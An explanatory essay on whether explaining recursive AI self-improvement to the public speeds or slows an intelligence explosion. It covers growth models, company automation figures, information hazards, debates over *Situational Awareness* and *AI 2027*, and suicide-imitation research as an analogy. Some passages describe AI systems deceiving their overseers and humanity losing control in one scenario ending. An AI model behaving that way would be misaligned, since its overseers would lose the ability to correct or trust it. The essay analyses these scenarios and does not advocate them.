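# Can explaining recursive AI acceleration to the public make it more likely?

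## What is being explained, and how an explanation could change the outcome

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding, testing and training new AI systems. AI companies already use their own models for a good deal of this work, and since mid-2026 some have published figures on how much. If the trend went far enough, AI systems could build better successors, which would build better ones still, with little or no human work. Researchers call that process recursive self-improvement. If it compressed years of progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

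Whether any of this will happen is partly a technical question, on which well-informed people disagree, but it may also depend on how the feedback loop is explained to the public. Companies, scientists, journalists and campaigners now explain it to general audiences, often because they want the public to have a say in it. But a rival developer, an investor or a defence ministry can read the same explanation and conclude that the rewards are large and close. Publicity might therefore help bring the feedback loop about, or it might lead to scrutiny that holds it back.

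### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In rough outline, a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems, builds a system that can do some research tasks. It runs many copies at once, which enlarges its research workforce. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, data and code, which make the next system more capable or cheaper to run. The same computers can then hold a larger or smarter workforce, and the cycle repeats. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved system to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

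The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an expert-level system, which does not yet exist, would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

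Numbers alone do not guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The authors capture the balance in a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for research labour, and assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is how much extra progress extra labour produces. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(λ−β), and r is λ divided by β, the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is below 1, each doubling of labour produces less than one doubling of quality, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress holds its pace. If r is above 1, progress accelerates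 for as long as r stays there, though computational and physical limits must lower r at some point.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

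This number is a weak basis for a forecast. The 90% intervals around the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from hardware. Other omissions, such as improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, could mean that the true r is higher. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the growth theory behind the equation takes λ to be 1 or less, because researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r falls just below 1. This shows how sensitive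 r is to λ, but it is not a corrected estimate, since a fresh fit would probably change β too.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so values from the two papers are not interchangeable, even though the threshold is 1 in both. His main point is that if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, progress can still be extremely fast, but the curve cannot go vertical, even though the simpler equations imply that it does when r is above 1.

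Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider. Another is that research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody outside the companies seems to know whether experiments have to grow this way. The third friction is that tasks that resist automation could delay everything else, though the evidence for this comes only from theoretical models. The fourth is that some steps take time, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would limit acceleration. They conclude that the route to an explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence, and that productivity gains have not yet reached the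 level needed to start one.

### How far automation has gone

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and says the remaining gap is in judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust.

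Newer figures are meant to measure research more directly. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI instead measured how long its agents ran. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. People there still set the priorities and decide what to scale up, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agent-workdays also measure effort, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them.

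Nearly all of this comes from the companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases. The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4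 times when other developers' models are included.

Even a doubling would imply a much larger change in how researchers work, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that labour would need a boost of perhaps tenfold, but calls that figure very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

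### Who has explained it, and to whom

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, for a specialist readership. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. In a single sentence, Good promoted this machine as "the last invention that man need ever make" and warned that this was true only if the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

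For decades the audience stayed small. Ord lists Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil among those who wrote down equations for the process between 1985 and 2003, and credits the term recursive self-improvement to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Sceptics included the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that diminishing returns and other constraints would prevent any rapid escape from human control. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. The sample leans towards people interested in the subject, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom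 they found by searching for papers on this topic.

In 2026, explanations aimed at the general public began to appear. OpenAI's stated reason for offering them is that people need to understand where frontier AI is heading if they are to have a meaningful voice in it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three measures for the public to follow: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. News explainers followed within days. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press piece, reported that the companies do not agree on what the term means. It also included the views of physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thinks full autonomy may be the worst idea in human history, and computer scientist John Thickstun, who notes that people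 have for years used models to help write their successors. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, summarized the subject in short bullet points for Axios, including the critics' view that the milestone has more to do with automated coding than with doom. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and local television websites carried the finding the same day through Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

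These texts differ in what a reader could do with them. The news explainers are mostly about the harm a new capability could do, with one line on the capability pathway, or how someone could reach that capability. The company reports describe the pathway in more detail, including which tasks to hand over, how many agents researchers run at once, and where the bottlenecks have moved. Nobody could build a frontier system from these reports, but a competitor might well plan better after reading them.

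### Three meanings of "more likely"

An explanation could affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, how soon it happens, and how strong the safeguards are when it does. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Publicity can change whether anyone attempts recursive AI acceleration and whether anyone stops them, but it can't change the value of r. It can do little more to encourage attempts, since OpenAI has already announced March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. But a public that understood the process might support a ban. So if explanations change the chance that recursive acceleration happens, it seems easier for them to lower it than to raise it, at least while the leading companies are already committed.

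Timing is more open to change. Extra money, staff or chips could bring an explosion forward by months, which would matter to anyone preparing defences. Safeguards could also differ without any change in timing, since an explosion in the same month could take place under outside monitoring or in secret between rivals who trust nobody. A small episode from August 2026 shows how safeguards can change separately from timing. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, and the computing power allocated to Astra in the affected training work fell by a further 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total amount of work hardly changed.

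### Kinds of information hazard

In the 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a name to risks that arise from spreading true information and sorted them into types, partly by how the information is conveyed. Six of those types are useful here.

| Type | Where the harm comes from | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details that someone can put to use | The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers" |
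| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | Good's argument that a machine able to design machines could design better ones |
| Attention hazard | Pointing people to an idea that is already available | An explainer that brings a sixty-year-old idea to a minister or fund manager who had never taken it seriously |
| Template hazard | An example for others to copy | OpenAI's sequence of dated goals, from research intern to automated researcher, which another developer could adopt as its own plan |
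| Signalling hazard | What people give away about themselves by speaking | A company that reports AI leading 26% of its research, and so lets rivals judge how far ahead it is |
| Evocation hazard | A way of presenting the facts that stirs up harmful states of mind | The picture of a bomb made of circuitry above Scribner's explainer, if it leaves readers panicked or fatalistic |

Attention hazard looks like the main concern for public explanations of the feedback loop, because the idea has been in print since the 1960s and companies hold back the details that would most help a competitor. The typology covers only true information, but an exaggerated account could attract just as many builders as an accurate one. The typology also lists only harms, so it leaves out the ways the same explanation might help.

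### The routes from explanation to outcome

Explanations could affect the outcome most directly by influencing the people who build AI. A developer that learns a competitor has doubled its pace knows that the approach works, even if every method is redacted, and may shift its own staff and computers toward it. Engineers at the leading companies have little need of a news article to learn this, so any effect is probably on smaller or more distant developers. The same material might also lead some researchers to decide not to take part.

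Publicity may affect investment more than it affects engineering. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Prospective shareholders can read that as a reason to invest, even if regulators read it as a warning.

Governments could demand to see what happens inside the companies, which is where Chan and colleagues begin their policy proposals. They could also race each other. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could give rivals a reason to threaten pre-emptive action. An official who finds the argument convincing has reasons for both restraint and haste, and the choice may depend a good deal on what the official believes other governments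 are doing.

Voters act more slowly, through elections, campaigns and pressure on officials. Companies have this route in mind when they write about informed public debate. Such debate could lead to tighter rules, but it could equally lead to demands that one's own country achieve recursive acceleration first, or to indifference if people conclude that the outcome is already fixed.

The last route is through AI training data, and it doesn't require any person to read the explanation. Language models learn from public text, so an article about AI systems that deceive their overseers while building their successors may end up in the training data of the systems it describes. If models pick up behaviour from such descriptions, this would mainly affect safeguards. It could weaken or strengthen them, because stories about AI systems that report a problem and wait for instructions can also become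 training data.

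## Three positions on whether to explain it publicly

People have argued about this mostly over two pieces of writing that found readers far outside the AI field. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Both describe AI systems taking over AI research and, within a few years, producing superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Some critics think that writing like this speeds up the race it describes. Kokotajlo and others think silence would be worse, and a looser group of sceptics thinks such writing makes little difference either way.

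### Why explanation might speed the race

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to end up running a national superintelligence programme, which he called the Project, in a contest with China. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", and presented this as a description of where things were heading. That summer, a critic from the effective altruism community, which overlaps heavily with the AI safety field, disagreed, arguing that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the contest by persuading influential people that they were already in one.

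The critic relies on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In their account, someone with enough authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience cares about, usually the nation, and proposes an emergency response. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes a matter of security, and measures that normal politics would rule out become acceptable. The size of the harm does not determine whether this happens. Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens each year. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

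The historical part of the argument comes from international relations scholar Nathan Sears, whose dissertation examined why states fail to act against threats to all of humanity. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. Sears argues that states naturally respond with shared restraint if they see humanity as what needs protecting, but try to get ahead of rivals if they see the nation that way. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He concluded that joint action fails when the great powers settle on the national framing, because they come to fear each other more than they fear the shared threat.

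The critic then counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to an existential race with China, and only one clearly meant a danger to humanity from AI itself. Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, so he saw the danger mainly in the theft. Word counts prove little by themselves, but these fit the programme he laid out. Two of its three points were that superintelligence is a national security matter and that America must lead, and the other was that "we must not screw it up".

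The critic thinks the essay makes the race worse even if it was coming anyway, mainly because a government that believes its survival depends on winning will find it hard to hold back. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for caution near the end. But the country would get that lead by convincing officials that losing meant ruin, and the critic doubts that the same officials would then choose to slow down. The United States carried on with the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The critic also thinks the essay makes war more likely, because Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrents strengthens the motive for pre-emptive action that Chan and colleagues warn about.

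Another argument concerns cost. If superintelligence needs an enormous government budget, nobody will build it soon unless someone persuades the government to pay, so a writer who does the persuading brings the date forward. This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Kokotajlo said that by 2028 AI companies could be spending more on data centres than the whole American military budget, even if current trends slow. If he is anywhere near right, companies can try to build superintelligence without government funding.

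Sears's work also supports the critic somewhat less than it first seems to. Sears named three conditions that decide which framing wins: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the influence of the domestic groups behind each framing, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. A writer can try to change leaders' beliefs and perhaps strengthen one domestic group, but can do very little about the distribution of power. Officials may adopt the national framing when rivalry is already intense, in which case *Situational Awareness* would be a symptom as much as a cause. Three case studies aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

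Other scholars have taken up the idea, some critically. *Macrosecuritisation* means treating a threat to something larger than a state, such as humanity, as a security matter. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, presents the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale about how states adopt a dangerous technology and then get stuck with it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether security policy in the name of humanity would protect people or merely globalise power. Emergency powers can be abused whoever they are supposed to save, so replacing "the nation" with "humanity" in an explanation of AI would not make the explanation harmless.

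A simpler worry is that the promise of the idea spreads more easily than the danger. People quoting Good's line about the last invention can easily leave out his condition about control. One reader who agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's forecast still complained that he seemed to be telling believers they could get a hundred times richer if they acted early. People who want the reward can act alone, by buying shares or starting a company, while those who fear the danger usually have to persuade many others before anything changes. This seems to be the best reason to expect publicity to help builders first, though so far it is only an argument about incentives.

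### The argument over AI 2027

*AI 2027* met the same complaint, although its authors wanted nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. In their story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research while a Chinese rival steals its models. In one ending, the company races on and humanity loses control of its AI systems, and in the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge.

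Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, argued against it in Reboot's podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She objects that the scenario stresses its authors' forecasting credentials and tells a very smooth story, so readers who haven't thought much about AI will conclude that the outcome is more or less inevitable. She adds that it says little about where people could step in and change that outcome. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging, and she asks what use that is. She compares the process to venture capital, where investors fund something because of the hype, and it then wins its market because of that funding. Online commenters call this *hyperstition*, a story that comes true because people believe it and act on it.

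Huang describes two mechanisms. Excited investors would speed AI up directly, while discouraged readers would only stop resisting it. Her host makes a point closer to the securitisation argument. Predictions about the next pope had no effect on who became pope, but if analysts assume that a country wants to escalate, they read each of its moves as escalation, and their own side's reactions then cause real escalation.

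*AI 2027* anticipates this objection. Its website calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. In a footnote, its authors add that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they are emphatically not doing this and hope none of it happens. They separately warn that they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap either. They also invited readers to argue with them and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

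None of this quite answers Huang, who was talking about effects rather than intentions. Kokotajlo replied to her more directly. By her account, he said that he and his co-authors did not expect to have that much influence, and that their later policy proposals would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He added that there are no "adults in the room", so a broad public conversation is better than trying to get a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought this reasonable but suspected that he underrated his own influence, and asked why the team had not held off publishing until the proposals were ready.

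Huang was right about the size of the scenario's influence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "blew up bigger than expected", though that doesn't show which way it influenced people. His team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. It sets out what governments could do at each stage, which is close to what Huang had asked for more than a year earlier.

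### Why silence might be worse

Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy, for reasons he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. Many people in AI safety hoped that a responsible developer would reach AGI (artificial general intelligence) first, which Kokotajlo defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. That developer would then stop and use its lead to make the system safe. Publishing research would shrink the lead, and Kokotajlo also thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, so keeping quiet seemed the responsible thing to do.

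He no longer believes either part of this. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he writes that rivals will be racing about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He told Patel that he no longer expects the leading company to use its lead well, because many of its staff think misalignment is a minor problem they are already fixing, and others expect to solve it as they go. His loss of faith in the leader probably matters more to his argument than his claim about rivals does. If the leader would waste the lead anyway, publicity that shortens it does little harm, so his argument could hold even if there were some evidence that publicity speeds up competitors.

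Kokotajlo instead fears an intelligence explosion that hardly anyone knows about. When he wrote the essay, he guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expected companies to hide AGI for longer than that, because their leaders would fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy, and company executives and selected White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the president early, because a president who is already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. He thinks the most likely result is that the systems are misaligned and this small group believes they are fine. If the systems were aligned, the same group would hold unprecedented power.

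Kokotajlo supports this with a comparison to the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He notes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. He likewise expects the Chinese government to find out about AI work through spying and hacking, whether or not the American public is told, so secrecy would mostly hide the work from people who might have supervised it.

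*AI 2027* follows the same pattern. Chinese spies pass on the design of one OpenBrain model and the plans for the next, Agent-4, while the American public first hears of Agent-4 when someone leaks a memo to the New York Times. Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagine OpenBrain using safety to justify its silence. Safety researchers had long warned about AI that can do AI research, mainly because a company might use it internally and move too fast for anyone to keep up. OpenBrain cites this same dangerous ability as a reason not to inform the public. The scenario is fiction, but it is a fair warning about information hazards generally, because the people best placed to declare something too dangerous to discuss may also benefit from the silence.

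The Manhattan Project comparison works only for a rival government with excellent spies. A smaller AI company or a pension fund has no spies and may well learn about the feedback loop from the news.

Kokotajlo's remedy in the essay is mostly about what companies should disclose:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
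- Once their models reached agreed benchmark scores, companies would publish the best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to all the models a company was using internally.
- Companies would publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that they are not endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it openly without asking permission.

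Kokotajlo would still keep the models' weights, the files needed to run them, away from terrorists. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. In return, he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety case. He gave Patel a more modest version, with 100 or 500 alignment experts across companies and nonprofits working on the problem instead of ten inside one company. Alexander, his co-author, was less sure about safety cases in the same interview, and suspected that companies would write one for the public that was not the real one. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the overall argument, and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

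By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted much more. Under the Plan A he described to Lawfare, the United States and China would agree to "total research transparency". All new AI research and training would happen in data centres where inspectors from several countries would make sure that everything was logged and published. This would reveal the core methods, which Kokotajlo considers an advantage because he wants several countries to catch up so that no single company or government controls the technology. But he combines this openness with a verified agreement not to let AI systems improve themselves as fast as they can. He also wants the parties to be able to destroy the new data centres if the agreement collapses. After years of construction, the race would otherwise restart at a higher speed than before, since his rough guess is that ten times the computing power would make research about three times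 as fast. His support for openness under these conditions does not imply that publishing capability pathways is safe without an agreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend speaking openly on different grounds. Some of their allies had advised talking about job losses, deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism instead of superintelligence, because they sound less alarming. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons against this. Listeners notice when someone is steering them, and then trust that person less. The caution is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to the real concern. Rules written for deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence.

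His evidence is mostly personal experience. Soares recalls dinners at which people worried about AI raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorists. A sitting elected official replied that he had a much more urgent fear, which was that recursively self-improving AI might produce a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and that someone might build it within three years. So at least one politician had understood the full argument and was frightened by it, with no apparent wish to build one first. But officials who accept dinner invitations from AI safety campaigners are hardly typical, and Soares admits that the sympathetic ones can't solve the problem unless many more join them. His argument is also narrower than it may seem, because a speaker can say plainly that superintelligence might kill everyone without describing how a company would automate its research.

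### Why it might change little

Many people doubt that public discussion matters. The simplest reason is that AI companies have a commercial incentive to automate their own research, with or without publicity. Doing so would save them money on some of the most expensive staff in the world and get them their next product sooner. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo why China had not woken up to AI in the way his scenario described, he answered that a lot of companies and governments were already in the process of waking up.

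On this point Kokotajlo partly agrees with the sceptics, since he also thinks rivals will race as hard as they can regardless of publicity. But it might still speed them up by bringing in more money, chips and researchers. The commercial argument is a strong reason to think the leading companies will try, but a much weaker guide to how soon they, or anyone behind them, will succeed.

Other sceptics think the talk is marketing. One online critic of *AI 2027* observed that most of its shakiest assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. The critic did not accuse anyone of lying, but thought that well-meaning people can hear so many persuasive investor pitches that they stop questioning them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that company leaders' statements might contain a lot of marketing, but that many researchers inside and outside the companies believe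 them, so the public ought to see what these people are planning. Marketing would leave things as they were only if it failed, because successful marketing brings in money, which renews the worry that explanation speeds the race.

Others think the alarm itself is baseless. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, writes that fears of all-powerful models that escape human control and start thinking for themselves "aren't based in actual reality". He treats recursive self-improvement as the latest excuse for panic, though he grants that it is concerning on the face of it. If he is right and recursive self-improvement cannot run away, then explaining it cannot cause an intelligence explosion. It could still cause a race, because governments act on what they believe, as the United States did over the supposed missile gap. Higgins also argues mainly against the idea of machines thinking for themselves,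 and METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before does not depend on that idea.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could in principle check. One is whether developers and governments need to be told about the feedback loop. The leading companies plainly don't, so the dispute is about everyone else, and the anecdotes conflict. Patel had lunch in 2025 with a Washington journalist who said that none of the politicians he spoke to were aware of even the possibility of stronger AI systems. Soares was meeting officials from 2023 onwards who could recite the argument that AI could cause extinction. Both accounts may be accurate, since they involve different people. The case for openness holds only if rivals already understand the feedback loop and the public does not. It is easy to believe that Chinese intelligence understands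 it, but harder to believe that a mid-sized developer in a third country does, or the people who might fund one.

Another question is who reacts faster once they understand. In *AI 2027*, the president is the first outsider to get a full explanation, from the company, in early 2027. Kokotajlo told Patel that the company would use frightening demonstrations to lobby for less red tape and for help in slowing its competitors. Alexander added that the way to win over a president is to play up national security. Congress and the public get involved only after the leak in October. So even the advocates of openness expect the people most likely to speed up AI development to hear first, and they propose telling everyone else sooner.

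Restraint may well take longer to organise than a race. Aschenbrenner's critic points out that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, took only about a year to draft and negotiate, but it also failed. Kokotajlo estimates, with great uncertainty, that superintelligence would follow fully automated AI research by a few months to a year. If that is about right, diplomats who wait for full automation before they start talking will probably be too late, which is a reason to explain the process early even if that carries some risk.

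They also disagree about whether wording matters. Sears thought it mattered a great deal whom a speaker proposed to protect, and Huang cares whether readers can see anything they could do themselves. If commercial incentives settle everything, neither makes any difference. *AI 2027* is an awkward case for all of them. It includes disclaimers and a hopeful ending in which people slow down, but at least one critic still read it mainly as a warning about losing to China and blamed its thriller style for obscuring the safety message. Another reader objected that American officials had seen every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so the scenario could hardly have given them the idea. Determining which of them is right would take evidence about what readers believed beforehand and whether a different telling of the same facts would have left them believing something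 else.

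## What research on imitation effects has found

Suicide researchers have spent half a century studying a similar question, whether publicity about an act leads more people to carry it out. They call a rise in suicides after publicity an imitation effect, or the Werther effect, after the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe. Authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the novel because they feared that readers would copy his suicide, though nobody established at the time that readers did. In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation might affect a few people close to the person who died, but could not change a country's suicide rate. Most researchers agreed until the 1970s.

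### The first national test

*The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974) examined suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. For each story, it compared the number of US suicides that month, or the following month if the story ran after the 23rd, with an expected number. The expected number was the average for the same calendar month in the years before and after, which removes seasonal patterns and any steady trend. For example, a November 1965 story reported that a Ku Klux Klan leader had killed himself after newspapers revealed his Jewish background. The country recorded 1,710 suicides that month, 58 more than the expected 1,652, which is the average of 1,639 a year earlier and 1,665 a year later.

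Deaths exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 cases. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Phillips counted 2,034 excess deaths over the month of each story and the month after it, or about 58 per story.

The obvious alternative explanation is a shared cause, such as a recession that raises suicides in general, one of which might then make the front page. Phillips reasoned that the story would in that case appear in the middle of a wave of suicides, and he found no excess in the month before publication. He also found larger rises when the New York Daily News kept a story on its front page for longer. The average excess was about 25 deaths for stories that never appeared there and 197.5 for those that stayed for four days, though the only four-day story was Marilyn Monroe's death. Suicides in England and Wales fell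 by an average of 2.7% after stories that London's Daily Mirror left off its front page, and rose by 13.5% after the two that it featured. Two stories are very few, but the pattern is hard to explain if the news had no effect.

Phillips also considered grief as an explanation. If grief were responsible, the deaths of presidents should have had an even larger effect. Suicides rose after five presidential deaths and fell after three, about what chance would produce.

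Durkheim had also suspected that publicity only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. Phillips found no compensating dip in the months after the stories, so they were not simply bringing suicides forward by a month or two, but he could not rule out a longer shift. Any attempt to measure the effects of explaining AI would face the same difficulty in telling whether the explanations caused something new or only made it happen sooner.

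Later work supported Phillips only in part. In 2005, Hittner re-analysed data from two classic articles with a different outcome measure and found partial support for an imitation effect. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) looked at the week after 38 national broadcasts in the 1970s and found 1,666 teenage suicides where 1,555 were expected. Suicides rose about 7% among teenagers and less than 0.5% among adults. The rise was as large after feature stories and general information about suicide as after news stories, so it did not seem to depend on reporting a particular death.

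### What the pooled results cover

The most careful summary is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 usable studies and based their main results on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias. They asked three separate questions:

| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Change (95% interval) |
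|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | Up 13% (8% to 18%) |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by that method only | 11 | Up 30% (18% to 44%) |
| Suicide in general | All suicides | 5 | Up 0.2% for each extra article (down 0.3% to up 0.8%) |

People often quote the first two figures as though they applied to any report of any suicide, and even specialists do this. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) attributes the 13% to all 31 studies and to "extensive reporting", although it comes from 14 studies of celebrity deaths.

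The 30% figure alone would be less worrying, because it could mean that people who were going to die anyway chose a different method. The rise in total deaths suggests that a change of method doesn't explain the whole increase. The rise covers a short period, typically about four weeks, but it is large for a population-wide effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compare it with the 2009 financial crisis, which was associated with a 6% increase over a longer time.

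For suicide reporting in general, the pooled studies found essentially no average effect. They typically followed deaths for only a day, and their broad search terms included both sensational reports and stories about recovery. None of the 31 studies assessed whether reports followed the recommended practice, so the average could be close to zero because some articles do harm and others help. This is one reason to doubt that publicity has a single effect that would apply elsewhere.

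Results also vary across the celebrity studies far more than chance would explain. The average rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other public figures, who included regional politicians most people had probably never heard of.

Publication bias is a further worry. Researchers may not submit studies that find nothing, or journals may reject them, which makes the published average too high. Plotting each result against its precision can reveal this, since the less precise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In the 14 celebrity studies they did not, and weak or null results seemed to be missing, so the 13% is probably somewhat too high. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowers it to 10%, as does keeping only one of the three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The results for deaths by the same method showed no such gap.

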